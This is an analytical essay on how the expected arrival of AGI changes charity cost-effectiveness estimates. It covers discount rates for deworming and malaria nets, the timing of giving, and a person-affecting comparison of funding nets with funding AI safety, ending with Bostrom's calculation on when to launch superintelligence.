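Deworming does worst because a treated child has to grow up before earning anything extra. The assumed schedule of benefits seems about right, since raising the discount rate from 4% to 7% removes 48% of their value, close to the 45% to 46% loss that OscarD found.

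The benefits of schooling are nearly as vulnerable to AGI's arrival, even if AI makes schooling much better first. In the comments on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post urging people in every field of charity to plan for AI, one reader mentioned at least two evaluations of AI tutoring in African countries that found extraordinarily large effects. Another cited an estimate by Vadim Albinsky of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that a charity teaching reading and arithmetic with adaptive software was about 11 times as good as giving cash. Better teaching raises pupils' future earnings, but that benefit still depends on their having time to earn the money before AGI arrives.

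Cook's formula assigns no value to the years a saved child lives after AGI arrives, so the row for nets is wrong unless AGI is certain to kill everyone. A saved life therefore fits neither of his categories.

A small change to the sums repairs this. Let K be the share in the table and q the average value of a year's benefit after AGI, compared with the same year's benefit if AGI never came. The programme then keeps:

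K + q × (1 − K)

For extra income, q might be close to zero. For a child's life, suppose AGI has a 75% chance of going well and a year afterwards is only as good as an ordinary one, so that q is 0.75. Nets then keep 87% of their value if the chance of AGI arriving is 3% a year, and 79% if it is 10%. These figures leave out any lengthening of life. If the good outcome added about 13 years to the child's life at the 3% rate, or 17 at the 10% rate, nets would be worth as much as if AGI never came. Bostrom's low case, in which AI adds 20 years, is more than either.

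Like Samin, one reader of Cook's post looked for ways to keep people alive only until an aligned superintelligence appears. The reader suggested HIV treatment, which might be too expensive to fund for a lifetime but good value for a year, and much cheaper nets that might wear out after 12 months. The cheaper nets would probably save little, since GiveWell already counts only 1.2 years of protection from a net in its Nigerian example.

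### Do the benefits really end when AGI arrives?

Setting q to zero for income assumes that AGI quickly makes poor people rich or kills them. The forum discussion *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* begins with the case for that assumption. If AI does most of the work in the economy, growth could be so fast that a slightly higher wage hardly matters. Even if the higher wage simply added to the gains from AI, the post argues, nobody can predict well what a deworming programme will do in such a strange world.

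A commenter objected that AI would have to go well for poor people in developing countries in particular. Industrialisation and computing probably reduced poverty overall, but slowly and by less than people might have hoped. The original poster answered that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more for people in poor countries than any known health programme. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the point about speed, since many rural Zambians are still very poor more than two centuries after industrialisation began in Britain.

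Suppose AGI's benefits take ten years to reach the people in the small example, and the slow programme matters until they do. At a 10% yearly chance of AGI, the programme is then worth 188 units instead of 96. This increase applies only if AGI goes well, since a catastrophe would end the programme's benefits at once.

Schooling could also lose most of its financial return while its former pupils are still poor. If AI replaces most human labour, a person who stayed in school longer may have no job in which to earn more, but a family that had used a cash grant to buy a metal roof would still have the roof.

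Cook's assumption may fit animal welfare laws least well. One contributor to *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* pointed out that AGI could go well for people without going well for animals. Factory farming might continue, and a law against cages would then still matter. The law would matter far more if AI systems fixed human values roughly as they stood at the time. An animal advocate replying to *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* thought AI systems would likely do this, and expected those values to include only mild concern for animals. But he also thought that changing society's attitudes was too slow to work now, and that advocates should try to influence AI developers directly.

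Other animal programmes produce benefits sooner. Another reader estimated that a campaign to bring forward the electrical stunning of farmed shrimp by ten years would keep half its value even if the world were certain to end in ten years. His estimate that the campaign is more than 64,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities is less useful, because it depends on contested guesses about what shrimp feel.

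### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell already makes some allowance for upheaval in the 4% discount rate mentioned earlier. GiveWell (2020) explains the rate in an internal memo, which was checked less formally than GiveWell's published work usually is. The rate applies to later income, including the extra adult earnings of children who avoid malaria or receive deworming treatment. GiveWell doesn't apply it to deaths averted.

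The largest part, 1.7 points, comes from expecting poor people to get richer. The memo assumes that consumption grows by 3% a year and that each 1% rise in a person's consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar to them by about 1.59% (a parameter called η). GiveWell measures gains as percentages of consumption, and under these assumptions the value of a given percentage gain falls by about (1.59 − 1) × 3%, or just under 1.8%, each year.

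Any allowance for AI would be part of the 1.4 percentage points for upheaval, which are based on a researcher's judgement. If all 1.4 points were for AGI, leaving nothing for wars or coups, they would imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2069. James Snowden, who did most of the work, recommended the 4% total. Caitlin McGugan, who gave an independent view, preferred 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

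The memo also explains why GiveWell adds nothing to its discount rate for impatience. People use savings accounts and similar devices to keep themselves from spending, which suggests they often don't endorse their own impatience.

Outside critics disagree about how far to raise GiveWell's discount rate. OscarD thought it was significantly too low because of AI and tried 7%. Sanjay Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, tentatively recommended 4.8%, which would make deworming about 15% less cost-effective. For *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, the research group Rethink Priorities spent less time on the allowance for upheaval than on other parts of the rate, because the reviewers doubted they could make much progress or would recommend a major change.

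Joshi also thought that GiveWell applied the allowance for catastrophe inconsistently to income and years of life. Extinction should reduce the value placed on both, while an AGI that makes everyone rich should reduce only the value placed on income. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and kills everyone in a quarter of cases, the annual discount for AGI should be about 3% on income and 0.75% on years of life. GiveWell's rate of zero for deaths averted therefore slightly overvalues saving lives if AI never lengthens them, and undervalues it if AI lengthens them much.

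On most estimates, the risk of extinction alone would justify a fairly small discount on future benefits. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, someone asked how Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, accounted for existential risk. The answer used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.2% a year, which is far below the 3.5% discount rate the organisation was using.

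GiveWell's recent public statements about AI concern its use in research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes asking AI to find faults in GiveWell's work. About 85% of the criticisms in earlier tests were mistaken or seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions, though staff had the impression that relevance had improved by December. GiveWell's September update (2026) doesn't mention AGI and attributes the organization's rapid growth to a larger and more experienced research team, cuts in foreign aid, and the prospect of substantial new donations.

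### If nobody knows when AGI will arrive

GiveWell could reasonably answer that AGI timelines are too uncertain to build into a spreadsheet. A sceptical reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* made a similar point, citing clever people whose confident predictions had failed, such as Paul Ehrlich in *The Population Bomb*. A student who gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 and 50% by 2060 thought it "silly to cut out everything that happens after 2040". The student is right on that forecast, because it implies a chance of about 2% a year. At that rate, the slow programme in the small example keeps three-quarters of its value.

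But uncertainty doesn't justify a discount of zero. If a donor gives equal weight to a yearly chance of 3% and one of 10%, the slow programme is worth 148 units, the average of 200 and 96. That is about half what it would be worth without AGI.

Using a single middle rate errs in the other direction. At 6.5% a year, the slow programme is worth only 133, less than the average of the two separate results. A slow programme does most of its good in futures where AGI comes late, and a middle rate gives those futures too little weight. OscarD made this argument about GiveWell's 4% rate in a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*. He found that assigning probabilities to several rates could raise the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by more than 10%, though he called his numbers "very dodgy". A funder who took both of his posts seriously would raise the average rate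 to account for AI and stop treating the rate as a single known number.

### Giving now or waiting

Short timelines also bear on when to give. A donor who waits a year earns interest but risks AGI arriving before the money does any good. Write r for the interest rate, a for the yearly chance of AGI, d for the share of its usefulness that money loses when AGI arrives, and g for the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same good. Waiting a year pays if:

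(1 + r) × (1 − a·d) > 1 + g

If a donor earns 5% interest, the cost of saving a life stays the same, and money becomes useless after AGI, waiting a year to give saves more lives on average only if a, the chance that AGI arrives during that year, is below about 4.8%. When a is 3%, waiting increases the expected number of lives saved by about 2%, and when a is 10%, it reduces that number by more than 5%. If money would still be half as useful after AGI, perhaps because many people had lost their jobs and needed help, the threshold doubles to about 9.5%.

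Cook thinks money will most likely not be useful. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, his best guess in 2025 was that AGI would lead to human extinction or loss of control. He suspected most good outcomes would be so unlike the present that private savings might matter little. He favoured giving faster, but agreed that "dumping" money at the last minute was "a bit silly".

The cost of doing good is rising too. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered its funding threshold from eight times its benchmark to six because it expected more money. The least effective programme it would fund does a quarter less good per dollar than before. For a donor whose gift would go to programmes near that threshold, the drop outweighs five years of interest at 5%.

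Large funders are speeding up for similar reasons. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called that year's sum a "one-off surge". Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced commitments that bring the three-year total to $4.5 billion. He expects other donors to arrive soon and make lives more expensive to save, and charities need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums. He doesn't give AGI as a reason, although Coefficient Giving's description of its separate work on AI and biosecurity says transformative AI "may arrive soon".

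Charities need time to expand, which is a problem for Cook's plan to hold money for a final year of fast spending. His formula allows for diminishing returns, so if α_F were 0.5, spending ten times as much in one year would do only about 3.2 times as much good, though it still assumes that organisations could take the money. Cash transfers might expand quickly enough, but a pain-relief programme would need trained staff, supplies and permission to handle controlled drugs. A funder who wanted one ready for the last year before AGI would have to start paying for it well before then.

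A different objection is that nobody who expects AGI soon should be thinking about any of this. Jackson Wagner commented on Cook's post that it "almost seems like parody" for a global health funder to become convinced AGI is imminent and then rush money into quick relief instead of trying to influence AGI. Cook replied that global health was worthwhile in its own right. The biologist who had asked about giving timelines had neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to work on AI safety, and felt that the remark was aimed at people in the same position. Wagner then explained that he had meant very large funders, and that anyone giving to effective health charities was doing something admirable. His objection gives large funders a good reason to look beyond global health, but it doesn't help someone who has already decided to give there choose between deworming and nets.

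Wagner also suggested work between the two fields, such as lobbying to get new AI-designed medicines to poor countries quickly. This would raise s, the chance that a rescued child benefits from AI. In the earlier example, halving s cut the value of saving the child from 303 years to 176, so faster access to medicine could make nets much more valuable. Donors may have reason to wait before funding this work. Wagner expects a period in which AI is transforming the economy but ordinary people can still affect the outcome. By then, it should be clearer which medicines are coming and what is stopping them from reaching the poorest countries. But more people will also be working on the problem, so each donor's money may make less difference.

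## Malaria nets or AI safety, counting only people alive today

A donor who expects AGI soon can also move all their giving from global health to AI safety, meaning research and policy work that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. People usually defend this choice by pointing to the vast number of people who might live in the future. A person-affecting donor gives those people no weight, so safety work is worth funding only if its benefits to people alive now justify the cost.

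In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what someone who counts only people alive today should do if none of them will live to see very advanced technology. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, a loss he thought broadly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but it wouldn't automatically come first, and donors would have to work out in detail where their money did most good.

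The answer changes if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from such technology. Technological forecasts fail so often that Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. If the technology gave people another 10,000 years of life, a 1% chance of it would add 100 years on average, more than the 40 years they would otherwise lose to extinction, and Bostrom had far longer lives in mind. He wasn't sure how much people would gain from astronomical wealth, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less, but he saw no reason why the benefits of longer lives and greater mental powers had to diminish quickly.

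Extinction is then much worse for people alive today, because it would end their chance of such a future. An ordinary death before the technology arrives would do the same. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting donor should care about both preventing extinction and keeping present people alive until they can benefit. AI safety serves the first aim and bed nets the second.

### Counting deaths

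The simplest comparison counts the expected deaths that each cause prevents. An early comment on the forum LessWrong valued removing a 0.1% risk of killing everyone at $14 billion, or seven million expected deaths at $2,000 each. A later estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum set the most to spend on removing one percentage point of risk at $234 billion, or 78 million expected deaths at $3,000 each. If safety work can remove a percentage point for less than that, it saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities.

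With 8.2 billion people alive and a cost of $4,500 per life saved, a percentage point is worth 82 million lives, or $369 billion.

Malaria nets are a demanding standard for AI safety to meet because they save lives for so little money. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, more than 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save one. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk was worthwhile without counting future generations. A government could therefore be right to fund safety work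 for its own citizens even if a donor who can save lives anywhere should choose nets.

### Adding the good outcome

Comparing malaria nets with AI safety by the number of deaths prevented leaves out how long the people saved will live. A child saved from malaria might still die in an AI catastrophe, while someone saved from the catastrophe might live for a thousand years.

Using the terms from the first section, $4,500 spent on nets saves one child, who gains V years on average. Spent on safety, the same $4,500 moves a small probability, δ, from catastrophe to the good outcome. For each of the N people alive, that change replaces the L_D years before the catastrophe with s × L_G years. Safety work does more good if:

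δ × N × (s·L_G − L_D) > p_G·s·L_G + p_N·L_N + p_D·L_D

If L_G is very large, the terms without it hardly matter. The product s·L_G is then on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

δ > p_G / N

With p_G at 0.3 and N at 8.2 billion, safety work is better than malaria nets if each $4,500 lowers the risk by more than about one in 27 billion. A donor should therefore be willing to pay up to about $1.2 trillion to lower the risk by one percentage point.

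The table shows this maximum price for different lifespans. Without life extension, an average person has 40 years left, or 15 if there is a catastrophe, so avoiding the catastrophe gains them 25 years.

| Good outcome | Years gained by a child saved (V) | Years gained by a person moved out of catastrophe | Most a donor should pay for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life extension | 49 | 25 | $190 billion |
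| 1,000 years | 303 | 885 | $1.08 trillion |
| 1,400 years | 411 | 1,245 | $1.12 trillion |
| No limit on L_G | – | – | $1.23 trillion |

The price is more than six times higher with very long lives because a child saved from malaria by a net still has only a 30% chance of the good outcome. A person moved out of catastrophe is moved into the good outcome, so that person's average gain equals that of 3.3 rescued children combined. Without life extension, moving a person out of catastrophe is worth only about half as much as rescuing a child, because the child has most of her life ahead of her, while the average person is older and would have had 15 more years anyway.

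After that, the exact length of a very long life makes little difference. Someone who expects 1,000 years and someone who expects 10,000 would have very different estimates of V but would pay almost the same for safety relative to nets. But discounting at the 3% rate used earlier lowers the maximum price to about $260 billion.

The simplified condition no longer includes p_D, the probability of catastrophe. p_D still limits how much risk safety work can remove, and probably affects the cost of removing it, but a high p_D isn't in itself a reason to prefer safety work. The chance of a good outcome, p_G, affects the condition directly. The maximum price falls to about $600 billion if p_G is 0.6, because a rescued child is already likely to do well, and rises to $3.7 trillion if p_G is 0.1.

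The calculation also assumes that the probability taken from catastrophe goes to the good outcome. If safety work only stopped anyone from building superintelligence, it would replace catastrophe with no transformation, and people would gain 25 years each. Nets would still give the child a 30% chance of a very long life. With L_G at 1,000, a donor should then pay only about $30 billion to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point.

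Living people have much more to gain from AI if it improves medicine. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction people would accept in return for AI. If extra consumption quickly loses its value to them, they accept no more than about 2% in return for faster economic growth. If AI also halves death rates, they accept about 25%. In his model, a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI, and the comparison between nets and safety counts deaths from malaria in the same way.

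### Older people and access

The $1.2 trillion figure is calculated as if everyone had the child's chance of living to benefit from AI, which is too high for old people. The next table uses rough assumptions about that chance, s, by age.

| Age now | Share of the world's people | s if treatment comes in 15 years | s if treatment comes in 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 33% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
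| 20 to 39 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 40 to 59 | 23% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 60 and over | 14% | 0.35 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.80** | **0.52** |

For very long lives, the condition becomes δ > p_G × (the child's s) / (N × the average s). If treatment comes in 15 years, the maximum price falls from $1.2 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If it takes 35 years, the price falls to about $750 billion, because the child would very likely live long enough to benefit but fewer than half of today's over-40s would.

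Unequal access has the opposite effect. The average person is richer than a child in rural Zambia and more likely to live somewhere that gets new medicine early. If the child has only an even chance of access, so that her s is 0.45 while the average stays at 0.80, the maximum price is about $2.2 trillion. A donor who doubts that AI's benefits will ever reach the poorest countries should therefore find safety work more attractive relative to nets, although the people who gain most from it will mostly be richer.

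### Each cause makes the other more valuable

Nets and AI safety compete for a donor's money, but success in one raises the value of the other. Moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to the good outcome adds about nine years to V, which makes saving a child worth about 3% more. GiveWell expects its grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to save 67,000 people. If they all had the same prospects as the Zambian child, the change would be worth roughly 600,000 years of life, as much as saving another 2,000 children.

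A larger improvement would matter far more. With no chance of a good outcome, a 0.5 chance of catastrophe and a 0.5 chance of no transformation, V is 37.5 years. If safety work then moved 0.3 of the probability from catastrophe to the good outcome, V would be 303 years again, about eight times as much. People who fund nets therefore have a strong interest in AI going well, even if they never fund safety work.

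Saving children also makes safety work more valuable, because each child saved is one more person it could help. But this effect is tiny, since saving a million children adds only 0.012% to the world's population.

An ordinary donation to one cause is too small to noticeably change the value of the other, so a donor does the most good by giving the whole gift to whichever cause achieves more with the next dollar. Progress on safety shifts that choice toward nets, because as p_G rises, nets become more valuable while the number of years gained by someone moved out of catastrophe stays the same. At a p_G of 0.4, the maximum price of a percentage point falls to $920 billion.

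Money made from AI is also starting to pay for nets. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, Coefficient Giving donates the gains from certain AI-related investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. This keeps its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that the policies would affect. Coefficient expects these investments to bring the foundation hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although their value is uncertain because they are shares in companies.

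### How much risk money can remove

The calculations so far give what a donor should be willing to pay for a percentage point. The actual cost depends on δ, the number with the weakest evidence in the comparison. Nobody has observed safety work preventing a catastrophe, so we have no equivalent of the trials that show how many children nets save.

The Pennsylvania student whose calculator compared an AI safety career with donating assumed that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. The student took the 5% from the low end of a range suggested in a forum comment. The student admitted that nobody has measured it, and that whether the estimated reduction in risk from the whole field of about 1,100 people is 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on this guess.

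In the calculator, the field's total is roughly 15,000 years of research. Assuming another 15,000 years would cost $200,000 each, including overheads, doubling the total would cost $3 billion. If p_D is 20%, as in the worked example, a 5% cut in that risk is one percentage point, so a point costs $3 billion. If the risk is 0.75%, as in the calculator, the same $3 billion lowers it by less than 0.04 points, and a full point would cost $80 billion.

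The student found that one new researcher would do as much good as a $13.6 million donation to GiveWell's charities. That result includes about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the eight billion alive today reduces the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still a large contribution from someone who expected to work for only 3.6 years before AGI arrived.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post that tested whether people alive today are reason enough to put existential risks first, estimates that AI safety work costs $375 per present life saved. It uses an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could cut the risk by a relative 1%. The post assumes 30 years of such spending and an initial risk of 10%, so $3 billion would remove 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to $30 billion per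 percentage point. Its comparable figures are $1,000 per life for preventing engineered pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health.

The table also gives a range of $125 to $1,250 for reducing existential risk in general. This range came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay to save a life. As a reader pointed out, it was not an estimate of what any project had achieved.

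*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the effect of one career in microdooms, each of which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one is worth about 8,000 present lives, or $40 million at $5,000 a life. The post has three simple models:

- If 100,000 safety workers would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns, one more career now averts 49 microdooms.
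- If the 350 people then in the field were already cutting the risk by 10 points and a tenth of them did 90% of the good, the median worker averts 31 and the mean is 286.
- If growing from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 points, with every worker contributing equally, each averts about 10.

Each of these models assumes that a field removes 10 or 20 percentage points of risk and then divides the credit among its workers, so the assumption largely determines the result. One reader added that most research has little influence, that someone else would often have done it later, and that its effects fade. Even so, the price is low in the least favourable of the three models. Removing one percentage point of risk takes about a thousand careers, or $5 billion if each career costs $5 million in total.

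*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It covers existential risk in general and assumes that the total risk this century is only 1%, and that spending $1 billion a year lowers that risk by about a hundredth of its level. If everyone died at once, they would lose an average of 32.5 years of life each, or 247 billion years in total. On these figures, each year of life saved costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Lewis thought this was good value compared with much health spending in rich countries but worse than the best global health charities.

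| Estimate | What the money does | Price of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per doubling, with a 20% risk | $3 billion removes 1 point | $3 billion |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, equal contributions | $5 million removes 0.001 points | $5 billion |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $3 billion removes 0.1 points | $30 billion |
| 5% per doubling, with a 0.75% risk | $3 billion removes 0.04 points | $80 billion |
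| Lewis | $1 billion removes 0.00013 points | $7.7 trillion |

The first four prices in the table are below $190 billion, so safety work beats nets even without life extension. Lewis's price is about six times too high for safety work to beat nets, even with very long lives. He noted that extremely long lives for some survivors would make preventing extinction more valuable, but they would add to the value of nets too, so they can't reverse his conclusion. The highest price is more than 2,500 times the lowest, and most of that difference comes from guesses about how much risk there is and how easily people can reduce it.

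Lewis's estimate also spreads the risk evenly over a century, by the end of which nearly everyone alive today will have died of something else. A donor who counts only existing people should therefore care most about risks in the next few decades. This matters less for AI, because if an AI catastrophe is likely within 15 years, most of the people it would kill have already been born.

### What the next dollar buys

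The prices also depend on how much other donors have already spent. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
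| **Total** | **$490 million** | **$1.7 billion** |

*AI safety funder bulletin* explains that the 2025 figure for Coefficient includes only grants that the organisation has made public, so the figure may be too low. None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how much AI risk a society should accept, called underinvestment in safety "colossal", citing a field of about 400 people in 2022 and spending of around $50 million in 2020. The four funders above expect to spend more than 30 times that amount in 2026, so older complaints about neglect need revising. Society might still be spending far less than it should, but the cheapest opportunities are probably gone.

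Under the 5% rule, each doubling costs twice as much as the one before and removes slightly less risk. The next table shows how much more money the field could receive before nets became the better choice, all else equal.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Without life extension | With very long lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | $9 billion | $45 billion |
| 20% | $190 billion | $1.5 trillion |

With a 20% risk, donors have no prospect of reaching the limit soon. With a 0.75% risk and no life extension, the four funders would reach it in about five years at their 2026 rate. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projects that people and foundations made rich by OpenAI and Anthropic could give away about $37 billion a year, according to the technology news site TNW. If a quarter of that went to AI safety, donors would reach that limit in one year.

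Nets also have diminishing returns, and more funding for them is coming. Coefficient initially set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, then made the larger commitments mentioned in the previous section. If that money makes lives more expensive to save, a donor should be willing to pay more to save a life through AI safety too.

### When safety work does harm

Safety work might increase the risk of catastrophe, whereas a bed net is very unlikely to make malaria worse, even if it saves no one. A reader told the Pennsylvania student that much past safety research had probably done harm by making AI easier to sell, which brought in money and sped up development. Safety work on today's models might also draw researchers away from the problems that superintelligence will pose.

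In a discussion under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity that meant to reduce existential risk "ended up bringing about the end of life". Paul Crowley replied that donors don't have to be confident that the charity will help, as long as its average effect, counting the chance of harm, is a worthwhile reduction in risk.

Suppose a project has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its average effect is 40% of what it would be if it were sure to help, so removing a percentage point of risk costs two and a half times as much. The $30 billion estimate becomes $75 billion, still below $190 billion. Nets would be the better use of money only if the chance that the project helps were below about 58% without life extension, or below about 51% with very long lives.

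Those figures make safety work look more secure than it is. Someone who thinks a project is as likely to harm as to help should give it nothing, whatever N or L_G is, because both multiply an average effect of zero. If harm is more likely, the same large numbers multiply the expected harm. Donors can do more about this risk than about most of the other uncertainties by asking how a project might speed up AI development and choosing one less likely to do so.

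### Should a donor take the estimates literally?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, doubted that anyone could make such calculations reliably enough to act on them. In the 2010 discussion, he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and that cutting the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 1% would be very valuable. But he hadn't heard of any direct way of reducing existential risk that he expected to do more good than "everyday good works". He was also bothered that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the particular charity.

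He called this problem Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you give him money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, the expected harm from refusing seems to justify paying.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, answered that a small probability alone doesn't make something a mugging. A vote in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people consider voting there a mugging. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion. On the condition derived above, a reduction that size is worth about $120,000 given to nets. So even if his estimate is right, a donor who gives more than that over a lifetime would do more for living people by funding nets.

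Karnofsky replied that he had no objection to small probabilities if he trusted them. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He objected to probabilities that nobody had any real basis for estimating. Beckstead thought people could often still say that a probability was above some low threshold, and act on that.

Karnofsky developed the objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose a donor could spend $1,000 either to save a drowning child for certain or to fund medical research that, by someone's wild guess, would save two people. A donor who picks the option with the higher estimate lets the child drown. Karnofsky thought the guess should count for much less because it was a guess, just as a restaurant with three perfect reviews is probably not better than one that averages 4.75 stars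 across 200 reviews.

The method he proposed begins with a prior, which is what a donor would believe about an action before seeing the estimate. The donor then averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a value of X, and the standard deviation of the error is also X, the adjusted value is:

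X / (X² + 1)

When an estimate's likely error grows with its size, a more extravagant claim justifies less funding. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 40 becomes 0.025.

GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. If calculations about well-studied health programmes can go badly wrong, calculations about preventing an event that has never happened deserve even less trust.

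The philosopher Toby Ord accepted that donors should adjust rough estimates but disagreed about the prior. Karnofsky's formula assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are extraordinarily rare. Ord argued that this was the wrong distribution for cases like Pascal's Mugging, and that even a log-normal distribution doesn't exactly fit the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. A reader of *How much do you believe your results?* made the related point that if the best programmes are far better than the average one, an excellent result is less likely to be an error, and the correction should be small.

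Another reader of Karnofsky's post, David Barry, showed how much these estimates depend on the prior. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life for charities treating a parasitic disease and assumed it was among the best 5%. He calculated that the expected cost of saving a life through one of these charities is about $260 if nearly all of their costs per life fall within a tenfold range, and $4,500 if they vary ten-thousandfold.

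Whether nets or safety work looks better can also depend on the choice of distribution. At $30 billion for a percentage point, safety work is about 40 times as good as nets if lives become very long. Suppose a donor's prior is that the two are about equal, give or take a factor of 10, and that the estimate of 40 could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. With log-normal distributions, the adjusted median is that safety work is only twice as good as nets. The average is about 17 times as good, because safety work still has a small chance of being hundreds of times better.

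A more sceptical donor might start out thinking safety work is probably a tenth as good as nets. The middle estimate is then that nets are three times better, while the average still favours safety work by nearly three to one. The dispute is largely about whether to follow the middle estimate or the average. Ord considered it uncontroversial that donors should choose the option with the highest average, provided they calculate it correctly. Amodei understood Karnofsky to accept that goal but to think the averages are usually too hard to calculate, so rules of thumb and intuition work better in practice.

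Karnofsky's later career makes it harder to use his argument against AI safety. He helped found and lead Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder in the bulletin. He had objected to weak evidence, and he said from the beginning that he might change his mind about AI. The evidence that AI is dangerous has grown a great deal since 2011, but the evidence about how much a given sum reduces the risk has hardly improved. A donor who requires a measured result before giving should still choose nets, while one who will act on a rough average should choose safety work unless the risk is very small or the project seems about as likely to do harm as good.

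## Whether delaying AI for safety costs present lives

Some safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe without changing when AI arrives. Other work lowers the risk by delaying AI, as when a company tests a system for another year before releasing it or a government pauses development. About 170,000 people die every day, and if aligned superintelligence would have saved them, their deaths are among the harms of delay.

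### One day's delay

One estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the value of a day's delay at about $0.5 billion. It assumes that GiveWell's charities can save a life for roughly $10,000, or 50 cents per day of life. If AI has a 10% chance of killing ten billion people, postponing it by a day adds an expected one billion days of life, which would cost $0.5 billion through those charities. With 8.2 billion people and the $4,500 per life used in the last section, the figure falls to about $170 million.

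The opposite estimate counts the 170,000 people who die during the day of delay. Saving them at $4,500 each would cost about $0.8 billion. AI would have saved them only in the good outcome, so the expected cost of the delay is at most $0.8 billion times p_G, or about $230 million if p_G is 0.3. Slow delivery of new medicines doesn't reduce this cost much, because delaying AI by a day also delays each later delivery by a day.

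The forum estimate leaves out the people a good AI would have saved. The count of deaths omits the extra day of life everyone gets before a catastrophe, and it gives every death the same weight, however long the person might have lived.

Both effects can be measured in years of life. With p_D at 0.2 and p_G at 0.3, a day's delay adds about 4.5 million years of life by postponing a catastrophe. It loses 51 million years if the people who die that day would each have lived 1,000 more years, but only about 1 million if they would each have lived 20 more. The two effects are equal at about 88 years each. So even if a delay brings no extra safety, someone who expects only somewhat better medicine from AI should welcome it, while someone who expects AI to end ageing should see it as a large loss.

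Neither estimate includes any fall in the risk itself, which is the usual reason for wanting a delay.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how long a delay is worthwhile if it makes AI safer. He begins with a simpler choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it and 1,400 if it ends ageing. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

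(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. A more general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

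| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

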